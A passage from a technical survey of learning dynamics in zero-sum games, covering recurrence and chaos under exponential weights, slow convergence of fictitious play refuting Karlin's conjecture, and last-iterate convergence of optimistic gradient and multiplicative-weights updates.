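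They also find a conserved quantity, built from the penalty h, that plays the role of H and keeps the payoff differences bounded. A theorem that Poincaré proved in 1890 then applies. As a small set of starting points moves under the dynamics, its images all have the same volume and stay in a bounded region, so some of them must overlap. If the images at times 3 and 7 overlap, running the dynamics backwards for three units shows that the image at time 4 overlaps the original set. By this argument, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

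The theorem allows each player to use a different penalty, and it covers zero-sum polymatrix games and games that become zero-sum when each player's payoffs are rescaled. But it requires a completely mixed equilibrium. Without one, Mertikopoulos and colleagues show for two-player games that the conserved quantity falls until the players have dropped every action that no equilibrium uses. Play then keeps moving among the remaining actions. For example, if the row player in matching pennies gains a third action that always loses 2, the probability of that action shrinks to zero and the players end up circling as before. Convergence to a single point requires a unique and pure equilibrium.

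Recurrent paths need not form closed loops. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, recount that Sato and colleagues had already found chaotic paths in simulations of replicator dynamics in some zero-sum variants of rock-paper-scissors. Recurrence also rules out a Lyapunov function. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) proves that no continuous function of the strategies, other than a constant, can keep rising or keep falling along recurrent paths. Potential games, by contrast, always have a Lyapunov function, which gives learning a direction.

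### Discrete steps push play outwards

Players who move in rounds leave these loops. In 2018, Bailey and Piliouras (*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*) and, independently, Cheung proved that exponential weights moves away from a completely mixed equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some action has probability zero.

Cheung's proof again tracks H, the relative entropy between equilibrium and play. With step size η, H rises each round by roughly ½η² times the variance of each player's payoffs across its actions, summed over the players. A player's variance is zero only if the player is indifferent, so while every action has positive probability, the sum is zero only at equilibrium. If H stayed below some limit, play would remain in a region away from both the boundary and the equilibrium, where the sum has a positive minimum. H would then rise by at least a fixed amount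 every round and eventually pass the limit, which is a contradiction. So H grows without bound, and for any positive threshold, in every round after some point, at least one action has probability below it.

In matching pennies with step size η = 0.1, a lap near the equilibrium takes about 63 rounds, and each lap is 37% wider than the one before. With η = 0.01, a lap takes 628 rounds and is 3% wider, so a smaller step delays the drift but does not stop it. Far from equilibrium, each lap lasts about 16 rounds longer than the last, whatever the step size. By round 10,000 with η = 0.1, a lap takes more than 500 rounds, and at its extremes a player's less likely action has a probability of a few in a trillion.

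Play does not settle on the boundary either. Cheung proves that if a two-player zero-sum game has a unique, completely mixed equilibrium and the step is small enough, at least two probabilities fall towards zero and recover infinitely often. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) finds that in almost all zero-sum games exponential weights brings play close to pure profiles, even if the equilibrium is completely mixed, though its theorem does not cover rock-paper-scissors. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that actual play also concentrates around pure profiles when players see only sampled actions. Noise also prevents recurrence in continuous time. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) shows that the quantity conserved without noise grows without bound on average once noise is added. This holds both in zero-sum games with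 a completely mixed equilibrium and in the wider class of harmonic games, where play without noise is also recurrent.

Bailey and Piliouras show that the drift away from equilibrium persists when players use different penalties or step sizes, when step sizes decrease, and in zero-sum polymatrix games.

In matching pennies, the averages converge despite the outward drift, because each lap takes up a smaller share of the rounds played so far than the one before. Freund and Schapire's guarantee does not establish this for a fixed step size. As Cheung points out, it lets the players choose a step size to suit the number of rounds. If the step stays at η, the standard bound on regret per round approaches about 2η, not zero. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves a similar convergence result for follow-the-regularised-leader with the quadratic penalty when each player has two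 actions. Play reaches the boundary and stays there, but regret per round still tends to zero.

### Chaos

Cheung and Piliouras look at how a small cloud of starting points spreads out, again measured in cumulative payoffs. In continuous time, the cloud keeps its volume. In matching pennies, one round of exponential weights multiplies its area, measured in the players' log-odds, by

1 + 16η² p(1 − p) q(1 − q)

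This exceeds 1 whenever both players mix. In a general two-player zero-sum game, the factor is 1 + Cη² plus smaller terms, where C is a variance that is zero only in trivial games, in which each player has a dominant action. In all other games, the volume grows exponentially as long as all probabilities stay above some floor. But a player's cumulative payoffs change by a bounded amount each round, so the volume cannot grow faster than a power of time. So on some path in the cloud, a probability must eventually fall below the floor. Unlike the argument from H, this one does not require a completely mixed equilibrium.

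Because the cloud's volume grows, some nearby starting points must separate. Cheung and Piliouras conclude that the system is Lyapunov chaotic, with small differences doubling within a time of order 1/η². This is a weak sense of chaos, because a simple outward spiral satisfies it, and the dynamics near the equilibrium of matching pennies are only such a spiral. Large differences in cumulative payoffs can also correspond to almost identical strategies near the boundary.

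Stronger forms of chaos occur outside zero-sum games. In a congestion game, a population of drivers chooses between two routes that get slower as more drivers use them. If the drivers use exponential weights with a large step size, they all react to an empty route at once and overcrowd it. Play can then be chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke, which means that there are uncountably many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate. *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (2026) shows that such play can still have a stable long-run distribution, so an observer can forecast the share of time it spends in each region but not its state on a given day.

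### Learning that can simulate any computation

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, turned the question round. They started from a dynamical system and looked for a game in which learning behaves like it. They prove that replicator dynamics in some two-player game can follow any smooth system on a simplex, to any accuracy and for any length of time. The construction has three steps:

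1. They approximate the system by polynomial equations.
2. They treat each distinct term in those equations as a species in a population model, in which every species' growth rate depends linearly on the numbers of the others.
3. They convert numbers into shares of the total, which turns the population model into replicator dynamics with a payoff matrix that can be written down.

One example is a game with 11 actions per player that exactly reproduces the Lorenz system, a three-variable weather model known for its chaotic, butterfly-shaped path. The players' regret per round still goes to zero.

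Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, applied the construction to a polynomial system that can simulate any computer program. The learning path enters a particular region of strategies if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, so none can decide in general whether learning will ever reach a given region. The resulting game may need up to about 10¹⁷ actions, though this bound is probably loose.

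These games are not zero-sum, and the theorems cover only very special paths. Both players have the same payoff matrix and start from the same strategy, and play stays on a thin surface within the space of strategies. The theorems also do not establish Andrade and colleagues' further claim that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable. They argue that convergence is a special case of reaching a region, but a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in their proof encode the output of programs, not equilibria. For exponential weights in discrete time, they prove only that the method can simulate programs for any fixed number of steps, if the step size is small enough. The gap between the discrete and continuous paths can grow exponentially with time, so their proof does not extend to programs that run indefinitely.

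### What an average leaves out

These results are consistent with Freund and Schapire's theorem, which concerns average play. They refute only the claim that no-regret learners using the standard rules end up playing the equilibrium. Optimistic updates, studied in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* (Hadiji and Sachs, 2026), do bring play itself to equilibrium in zero-sum games. Cheung and Piliouras also conclude that if experiments show human players settling at equilibrium in zero-sum games, those players are not using the standard rules.

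Averages can be a poor guide to how agents will behave. Cheung and Piliouras give the example of two competing political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

Learners' average loss can also differ from their loss when they all play their average strategies. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each is its share of the traffic raised to the power p. If all the drivers switch roads together every day, each road carries half the traffic on average, as at equilibrium. But all the traffic is on one road each day, so the delay is 2^p times what it would be if the traffic were split evenly. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that learners who respond strongly to delays can fall into a pattern with exactly this ratio.

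They also show that a stronger regret guarantee would not be enough. Swap regret compares a player's payoff with what it would have been if the player had replaced every use of each action with some other action. Low swap regret for every player leads to correlated equilibria, but play can be chaotic in very small games even when swap regret vanishes at the best possible rate.

With neural networks, even computing the average strategy is a problem. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Each player adjusts its network's parameters, but averaging the parameters does not average the strategies they produce. For example, if a network's only parameter is the log-odds of Heads, it plays Heads with probability 0.50 at parameter value 0 and 0.98 at value 4, which average to 0.74. At the average parameter, 2, it plays Heads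 with probability 0.88. To play the true average, the player would have to keep its old networks and choose among them at random, or train a new network to imitate the mixture.

In *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019) find that play in zero-sum games with this indirect structure can be recurrent. From a substantial set of starting points, it can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium of the underlying game. Averaging has still worked well in practice for many such networks, as Cheung and Piliouras acknowledge, but it does not necessarily make the training itself converge.

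## 2014 to 2026: Karlin's conjecture on fictitious play is refuted

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies of play. This is follow-the-regularised-leader without the penalty. It is not a no-regret rule, so Freund and Schapire's argument gives no guarantee for it. But when both players use it in a two-player zero-sum game, neither faces an opponent who is trying to exploit the rule. The duality gap of their average strategies is still their summed regret divided by the number of rounds, so how fast the gap shrinks depends on how fast that regret grows.

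Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap always tends to zero, however the players break ties. Her proof is an induction on the size of the game. Over any long stretch of rounds, either some action is never a best reply, so that the players are in effect playing a smaller game, or every action is a best reply at some point, which keeps the cumulative payoffs close together. With m actions for one player and n for the other, the induction removes m + n − 2 actions before each player has one left, and the bound on the gap after t rounds is of order

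t^(−1/(m+n−2))

When each player has two actions, this is t^(−1/2), the usual rate for no-regret rules. With ten actions each, it is t^(−1/18). Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 would take 10¹⁸ rounds at that rate, compared with 100 at t^(−1/2). Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that t^(−1/2) is the true rate in every zero-sum game, and simulations seemed to support this.

### Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors

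Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Both players start with Rock and break ties in the order Rock, Paper, Scissors. Their actions then match in every round, so every round is a draw. The table shows the total each action would have scored against the opponent's play so far.

| Round | Both play | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2.00 |
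| 2 | Paper | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1 | −3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 10 | Rock | 2 | −3 | 1 | 0.40 |

Neither player has earned anything, so each player's regret is the highest total in the row, and the gap is twice that total divided by the round number. The runs last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, … rounds. Wang (2025) uses this pattern as a building block in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*.

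The runs lengthen because the three totals always add up to zero. When two of them are level at h, the third is at −2h and takes about 3h rounds to catch up. Each switch raises h by about 2/3, so after n runs the players have played t = n² rounds and h is about 2n/3. The gap is then about 4/(3√t), which is Karlin's rate.

The same bookkeeping works in every zero-sum game. Let S be the row player's highest total plus the column player's highest total, so that the gap is S/t. In a round where the players choose i and j, the row player's total for i changes by u(i, j) and the column player's total for j changes by −u(i, j). If i and j are still best replies afterwards, S has not changed. S rises only when a best reply changes, because the new best reply's total then exceeds the old one's, and it rises by at most a constant. How often the players switch therefore determines how fast fictitious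 play converges.

In continuous time there is no overshoot. The average strategy x moves straight towards the best reply to the opponent's average y, a rule that Wu, Mu and Yang (2024), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play Algorithm in Repeated Games*, write as

dx/dt = (BR(y) − x)/t

S then stays constant and the gap falls like 1/t, as Christopher Harris proved in 1998. Harris expected the same rate in discrete time, but Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, point out that discrete rounds slow the process.

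### Slow play through ties

Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found the first slow case in a simple game. Each player has n actions, and the row player wins 1 if the two choices match and 0 otherwise. The row player's best reply is the column player's most frequent action so far, and the column player's best reply is the row player's least frequent action. With a suitable tie-breaking rule, the gap falls only like t^(−1/n).

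With three actions, the construction repeats a cycle that starts when the row player has used all three equally often:

1. The column player has used action 3 most, so the row player keeps playing 3. The column player plays 1 and 2 until it too has used all three equally often.
2. The row player has now used 3 more than the others, so the column player avoids it. Both players confine themselves to actions 1 and 2 and play the two-action version of the game, breaking ties so as to make the gap as large as possible.
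3. The two-action game ends when the row player's three counts are level again, and S has grown by as much as it would have in the two-action game alone.

Daskalakis and Pan then nest the three-action cycle in a four-action game in the same way, and so on.

The players face ties throughout, and the rule that breaks them depends on the history of play. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished two versions of Karlin's conjecture. The strong version, which they had refuted, allows any tie-breaking. In the weak version, players break ties at random or by a fixed order of preference. Their simulations with random tie-breaking, on this game and on games with random payoffs, suggested that the weak version was true.

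Two partial results supported the conjecture. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved the rate t^(−1/2) for all games in which the row player earns a positive amount when the two players' actions match, possibly a different amount for each action, and nothing otherwise. The result assumes that each player breaks ties by a fixed order. The proof follows the arithmetic of rock-paper-scissors. Play goes through pairs of phases, and each pair raises S by at most a constant and lasts at least as long as the current value of S. This class includes Daskalakis and Pan's game, so their slow rate came entirely from the tie-breaking.

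Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved the same rate for generalised rock-paper-scissors. In these games, any number of actions are arranged in a circle, and each beats one neighbour and loses to the other, at stakes that may differ. The rate holds for any tie-breaking rule, provided that both players use the same one and start from the same strategy. The result extends to follow-the-regularised-leader with the quadratic penalty, whose total regret grows like √t from almost all symmetric starting points if the step size is a large enough constant. Large steps help in the proof because they make the rule resemble fictitious play. Earlier guarantees for this rule with a constant step covered only games in which each player has two actions.

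### Slow play without ties

In July 2025 Wang refuted the weak conjecture with a game with ten actions per player in which the gap falls like t^(−1/3). No ties occur after the first round, so no tie-breaking rule can make the gap fall faster.

Nine of the actions form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth only sets the starting totals in round one. The players stay in one copy for a long phase, then move to the next, cycling through the three. While they play in the first copy, the totals in the second rise and those in the third fall. Wang chose the payoffs between copies so that the totals in the second overtake those in the first exactly when a phase should end. By then the relative totals in the second copy are what they would be much earlier in a game of rock-paper-scissors. By the start of phase k, the players have played about 36k³ rounds, but the highest total is about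 2k², so the gap is of order 1/k. After a million rounds it is about 0.004, compared with 0.0013 in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, and after a trillion rounds it is 28 times as large as in the ordinary game.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026), Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed that fictitious play can converge more slowly than t^(−1/3). For every k ≥ 2 they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap falls like t^(−1/k). Again, both players start with a prescribed action, and every later best reply is unique. So no rate t^(−c) with a fixed c > 0 holds for all zero-sum games. The three developed the construction in exchanges with ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

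The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and makes the players switch actions more often. Ordinary play divides into numbered phases, each with one run of Rock, one of Paper and one of Scissors. Phase q has runs of 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds and raises the highest total by 1. In the next larger game, the players go through phases q to 2q − 1 in a row, which takes about 13.5q² rounds and raises the highest total by q. Phase 2q would normally follow, but the players instead play some extra actions for a number of rounds of order q². These shift the totals so that play resumes at phase q + 1, with all three totals higher by the same amount. This common increase doesn't affect play because the players only compare totals.

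Repeating this for q = 1, 2, 3, … brings the highest total to order q² after order q³ rounds, which gives the rate t^(−1/3). Ignoring a scaling factor in the actual construction, the highest total at the hundredth repetition is about 5,000 and the runs last 300 to 600 rounds. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, runs last about 15,000 rounds by the time the total is that high.

The payoffs are fixed before play starts, so the extra actions must become best replies at the right moments by themselves. Abernethy and colleagues use two kinds:

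- One action marks the end of each bundle of phases. Its payoffs copy those of the leading action, plus a correction that in effect counts what remains of the bundle. Its total therefore stays below the highest until the bundle ends, then passes it.
- The other actions, in two groups, reset the totals. Playing the early group lowers the totals of all the old actions, which keeps them out of the way. Playing the late group raises them again to the pattern that the next bundle needs.

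The game's symmetry makes this difficult. A reset action's payoff against an old action is minus the old action's payoff against the reset action, so the entries that restore the old totals also determine how the reset actions' totals change during the bundle. Those totals must stay below the maximum throughout. Abernethy and colleagues write the totals and run lengths as polynomials in q, which reduces infinitely many conditions to a finite set of equations, and show that these equations have a solution with the right signs.

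The enlarged game has the properties of rock-paper-scissors that the construction relied on, so the construction can be repeated. Applying it to a game with rate t^(−1/k) adds 2k + 3 actions and gives a game with rate t^(−1/(k+1)). The resulting games have 11 actions for the rate t^(−1/3), 20 for t^(−1/4) and 31 for t^(−1/5).

These games are extreme. The printed payoffs of the 11-action game have numerators of up to 46 digits. In the 20-action game, the first bundle and its reset take about 10⁶⁷ rounds, too many to simulate one by one, so Abernethy and colleagues confirmed the rate with simulations that skip over runs in which they can prove every best reply. Wang's game is much more ordinary. The payoffs linking its three copies are fractions no larger than 1/12 in size, and its first phase lasts 1,362 rounds. Karlin's rate may still hold for most games of practical interest, but nobody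 has identified the general property that guarantees it. The worst case for a given number of actions is also unknown. With 20 actions per player, the gap can fall as slowly as t^(−1/4), while Robinson's bound allows t^(−1/38).

### Faster variants

If overshoot at each switch slows fictitious play, players could try to anticipate the switch. In optimistic fictitious play, each player forecasts the next payoff totals by counting the latest payoff vector twice, then plays a best reply to that forecast. S can then rise in a round only if the best reply to the forecast differs from the best reply to the actual totals after the round. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimism Without Regularization* that in games with two actions each and a unique, completely mixed equilibrium, the players' total regret stays below a constant, however ties are broken. The gap of the averages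 therefore falls like 1/t, as in continuous time. Regret also stayed constant in runs of 10,000 rounds on games with 15 actions each, but there is no proof for larger games. The players still choose a pure action in every round, so only their averages approach a mixed equilibrium.

Letting the players move in turn does not have the same effect. In matching pennies, Lazarsfeld and colleagues show that the regret of alternating fictitious play grows at least on the order of √t from nearly all starting points.

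Markakis and Santorinaios change the weight of each new round instead. Ordinary fictitious play gives the latest best replies a weight of 1/(t + 1) in the new average. Their method uses the weight that makes the duality gap smallest. A fully greedy version can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players start at Rock, the best first step leads to one third Rock and two thirds Paper, where Paper and Scissors tie as best replies. If the players then choose Paper, any step toward it widens the gap, so the best weight is zero and the averages stop changing. "Almost greedy" fictitious play avoids this by requiring a small minimum weight. Its gap falls like 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game and may be large. Choosing the weight requires knowing both players' current averages, so the method is better seen as a way to compute an equilibrium than as a model of two people learning.

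### Approaching the equilibria without settling on one

A vanishing duality gap means that the averages approach the set of equilibria. If the set has more than one member, they need not settle on any of them. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, gives an example in which the row player's payoffs are as follows:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | ¼ |
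| B | 0 | 1 | ¼ |

The column player's only equilibrium strategy is action 3, which holds the row player to ¼. The row player can secure ¼ by playing A with any probability from ¼ to ¾, so every such mix is an equilibrium strategy.

Suppose that the row player's past frequency of A is between ¼ and ¾, and that it is currently playing A. The column player's best reply is action 3. Since action 3 gives the row player the same payoff from A and B, the row player has no reason to change and keeps playing A until its frequency passes ¾. The column player then switches to action 2, which within a few rounds makes B the better reply. The row player now plays B until the frequency of A falls below ¼, and so on. These swings never shrink, and each one triples the total number of rounds played. If the frequency of A is ¼ after 1,000 rounds, it reaches ¾ after about 3,000 and is back at ¼ after about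 9,000.

Tie-breaking cannot stop this. Moon shows that play starting outside the interval, as it does when the players have no history, never reaches a tie between A and B with the frequency inside the interval. At such a tie, the row player could alternate between A and B and hold the frequency still. The theorem covers every zero-sum game in which one player's equilibrium strategies are all completely mixed and fill a region of full dimension, like the interval here. Such games are rare in the sense that payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution give a unique equilibrium with probability one. They arise more easily when payoffs are whole numbers or follow another regular pattern.

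## 2018 to 2026: optimistic updates bring play itself to equilibrium in zero-sum games

Exponential weights and fictitious play bring the players' averages to equilibrium in zero-sum games, but not the strategies they actually use. A small change to the update does both. Each player counts its latest payoff vector twice and subtracts the one before, as a forecast of the next. Gradient play then becomes

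x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + η(2v_t − v_{t−1}))

and exponential weights multiplies each probability by exp(η(2v_t(a) − v_{t−1}(a))) before rescaling. These are the optimistic versions of the two rules. Popov published a form of the gradient version in 1980, but according to Orabona (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*, few people knew of it, and later researchers first proved weaker results.

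### Friction in the game xy

Suppose one player chooses a number x, another chooses a number y, and the first pays the second xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, exponential weights follows almost the same equations, with x and y as the distances of the players' probabilities from ½.

If both players take plain gradient steps at the same time,

x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_t and y_{t+1} = y_t + ηx_t

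As in matching pennies, play spirals outwards. The squared distance x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each round, which is 1.01 when η = 0.1, so the distance doubles about every 139 rounds.

The optimistic players use 2y_t − y_{t−1} and 2x_t − x_{t−1} instead of y_t and x_t. Since y has just moved by about ηx_t, the first player's forecast is roughly y_t + ηx_t, and its update is roughly

x_{t+1} ≈ (1 − η²)x_t − ηy_t

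The same holds for y. The forecast therefore adds a little friction, which pulls each player towards zero while the two circle each other.

For the exact factor, put z = x + iy. The optimistic update is then z_{t+1} = (1 + 2iη)z_t − iηz_{t−1}, and its solutions combine powers λ^t with

λ = ½(1 + 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²)), so |λ|² = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4η²))

With η = 0.1, the two values of |λ|² are 0.99 and 0.01. The second component dies out within a few rounds, after which the distance to equilibrium halves about every 137 rounds. Large steps make the forecast inaccurate, and the update stops converging once η exceeds 1/√3, about 0.58.

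Optimism approximates the older proximal step, in which each player responds to the strategy that the other will have after the update: x_{t+1} = x_t − ηy_{t+1}. The players cannot compute this step separately, because each new strategy depends on the other. The optimistic update guesses y_{t+1} by extrapolating from the last two rounds. Extragradient, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, guesses it by having both players take a trial step. They observe the payoff vectors there and use them to take the real step from the starting point.

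| Update | Factor on the squared distance | With η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | 1 + η² | 1.0100 |
| Optimistic gradient | ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) | 0.9899 |
| Extragradient | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 0.9901 |
| Proximal | 1/(1 + η²) | 0.9901 |

Extragradient needs two payoff vectors per step, and in a repeated game the players must actually play the trial strategies to observe them. The optimistic update needs only one. In Popov's form, a player keeps a base point b_t, makes its trial step with the previous payoff vector, and plays the result:

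x_t = Π(b_t + ηv_{t−1}), then b_{t+1} = Π(b_t + ηv_t)

Without the projections, this is the same as the one-line formula. Optimistic gradient play is thus extragradient with a trial step that reuses an earlier payoff vector.

### From trained networks to probabilities

Interest revived because of generative adversarial networks, whose training tends to oscillate and whose average strategies are hard to compute. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, tested optimistic updates on a toy network that had to learn the mean v of a distribution. The generator shifts random noise by θ, the discriminator applies a weight w, and the payoff is ⟨w, v − θ⟩, a copy of the game xy in each coordinate. With v = (3, 4), plain gradient steps cycled around v and optimistic steps converged to it. Adding momentum or a gradient penalty to the plain steps narrowed the cycle but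 did not remove it. On larger networks, an optimistic version of the optimiser Adam produced better-scoring images than Adam itself. The paper's theorem does not cover those networks, since it requires a bilinear payoff x^T A y with unrestricted x and y. It guarantees only that play reaches a neighbourhood of equilibrium that shrinks with the step size.

Liang and Stokes removed that limitation in *Interaction Matters* (2018). If A is square and invertible, the distance to equilibrium shrinks exponentially with a fixed step size. In the game xy, their step size is about 0.35, which multiplies the squared distance by 0.85 each round.

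In fact, Popov's theorem already covered more than this. It applies to any payoff that is convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, on any closed convex sets of strategies, and so to every zero-sum matrix game. Let L bound how fast the payoff vectors change as the strategies change. The theorem requires ηL < 1/3. As Orabona presents the proof, the Lyapunov function is

‖b_t − u‖² + ηL‖b_t − x_{t−1}‖²

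where b_t and x_t now list both players' points and u is any equilibrium. It falls each round by at least a fixed multiple of the squared lengths of the two half-steps. The half-steps must therefore shrink to zero, and any point that play approaches again and again must be an equilibrium. Choosing that equilibrium as u shows that play can never move away from it again. Play therefore settles on a single equilibrium even if the game has many, unlike the averages of fictitious play in Moon's example.

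This argument fails for exponential weights. If gradient play slows down, it is near an equilibrium, but exponential weights may slow down only because some probabilities are close to zero. Daskalakis and Panageas overcame this difficulty in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018), proving that optimistic exponential weights converges if the step size is small and the equilibrium is unique, as it is in almost all zero-sum games. Mertikopoulos and others gave a more general convergence proof, for updates with a look-ahead step, in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018). Orabona points out that a key implication in this proof fails for the entropy penalty, and that the obvious repair shows only that the actions still in use are equally good, leaving open whether an abandoned action would give a higher payoff.

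Orabona's own proof closes this gap with a lemma found with the help of ChatGPT. It shows that optimistic exponential weights converges to a single equilibrium, even when the game has several, for every smooth convex–concave payoff on probability simplices, provided that ηL < 1/3 (Popov's condition) and every action starts with positive probability. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

### Fast in each game, slower across all games

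Wei and colleagues proved the first convergence rates for matrix games in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020), where "linear" means exponentially fast. Their rate for optimistic gradient play covers every zero-sum matrix game, but their rate for optimistic exponential weights requires a unique equilibrium. The proofs use the fact that the duality gap in a matrix game is at least some positive constant times the distance from equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, the gap is 2|p − ½| + 2|q − ½|, where p and q are the players' probabilities of choosing heads. The rate for exponential weights also depends on the smallest probability that the equilibrium gives to an action it uses, which can differ between equilibria if there is more than one.

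These constants can be arbitrarily bad, so a player who does not know the game cannot use the rates to work out how long to wait. A rate that holds for all games of a given size must be slower. For example, if the payoff is σxy, with x and y between −1 and 1 and σ small, the squared distance to equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η²σ² per round, and the duality gap is σ(|x| + |y|). With a larger σ the players reach equilibrium quickly, and with a tiny σ they hardly move but the gap is small anyway. The worst σ for a horizon of T rounds is about 1/(η√T), which is 0.01 for η = 0.1 and a million rounds. After those rounds, players who started at x = 1 and y = 0 are still about 61% as far from equilibrium as at the start, and the gap is between 0.006 and 0.009.

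The gap falls exponentially in any single game, but in the worst case over all games it falls like 1/√T. Golowich and others proved in 2020 that extragradient and optimistic gradient play cannot beat this worst-case rate. In 2022, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, and independently Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel, proved that both methods achieve it. First-order methods that use anchoring, which pulls each step slightly back towards the starting point and fades over time, achieve a faster rate of 1/T. Cai, Luo and colleagues note that this matches the lower bound for all first-order methods, but that the constants in these results grow polynomially with the number of actions.

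### A two-by-two game that optimistic exponential weights handles badly

Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* that the optimistic version of exponential weights has no convergence rate like that of optimistic gradient play, even in games where each player has two actions. Many researchers had expected a better analysis to give such a rate, because exponential weights usually depends only logarithmically on the number of actions.

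In their game, the row player pays the column player the following amounts, where δ is a small positive number.

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ + δ | ½ |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let p and q be the probabilities that the row and column players give to action 1. Two differences determine play:

- The row player's action 1 is better than its action 2 by ½ − (1 + δ)q, so it prefers action 1 as long as q is below about ½.
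- The column player's action 1 is better than its action 2 by (1 + δ)p − 1. This is at most δ, but it can be as low as −1.

The only equilibrium is p = 1/(1 + δ) and q = 1/(2(1 + δ)). With δ = 0.01, these are 0.990 and 0.495.

Suppose both players start at ½ and use optimistic exponential weights with η = 0.1. The rough figures below come from tracking the players' log-odds.

1. The column player's action 1 does badly at first, so q falls to about 0.07. The row player moves to action 1, and by about round 130 p has passed 0.99. The duality gap is now below 0.01.
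2. The column player's action 1 is now the better one, but by at most 0.01 per round. Its log-odds rise by about 0.001 per round, so q takes some 2,500 rounds to climb back to its equilibrium value. All this time the row player's action 1 keeps winning, by up to 0.43 per round, and the probability of its action 2 falls below 10⁻²⁵.
3. Around round 2,700 q passes its equilibrium value, and the row player should start to use action 2. But the total payoff of action 1 is now hundreds of units ahead. The lead takes about another 2,500 rounds to wear off, and q goes on rising to about 0.92. The duality gap is now above 0.4.

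Play looks almost settled for thousands of rounds and then moves far from equilibrium. It eventually converges, but one full cycle takes more than 5,000 rounds and removes only about 5% of the relative entropy between equilibrium and play. Reducing δ tenfold makes the cycle about ten times as long and leaves its largest gap unchanged. So for any number of rounds, some game of this kind still has a gap above a fixed constant, and no bound that depends only on the numbers of actions and rounds can both hold for all games and tend to zero.

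Optimistic gradient play does much better in this game. Once p reaches 1, the projection discards any further lead that action 1 gains, so p starts to fall as soon as q passes 0.495, and q overshoots by only about 0.01. Cai, Kroer and colleagues call rules that discard the past in this way "forgetful". How a rule stores the past matters more than which penalty it uses. Optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with the quadratic penalty differs from optimistic gradient play only in carrying the whole lead forward, yet it also keeps a constant gap. The theorem covers constant step sizes and several other common penalties, including the logarithmic barrier. Cai, Kroer and colleagues conjecture that decreasing step sizes would not help, because smaller steps make the players slower to change course, and their simulations with adaptive steps showed the same cycles.

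### Where the energy goes

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explain the slowness with relative entropy, which Cheung used for plain exponential weights. In games with a completely mixed equilibrium, the plain version raises relative entropy each round by about ½η² times the sum of the players' payoff variances. With small enough steps, the optimistic version lowers it by between 1/20 and 5/4 of η² times the same sum. If a player puts almost all its probability on one action, the variance is almost zero and so is the progress, as in the second and third stages above.

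For games with a unique and completely mixed equilibrium, they prove an exponential rate whose constant shrinks like exp(−c/δ), where δ is now the smallest equilibrium probability. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, but with a very different constant c. With two actions per player, a uniform start and δ = 0.1, the factor exp(−c/δ) is about 10⁻¹² in the guarantee and about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the lower bound. Independently of δ, convergence can also be slow when payoffs respond weakly to changes in strategy, as with the payoff σxy for small σ.

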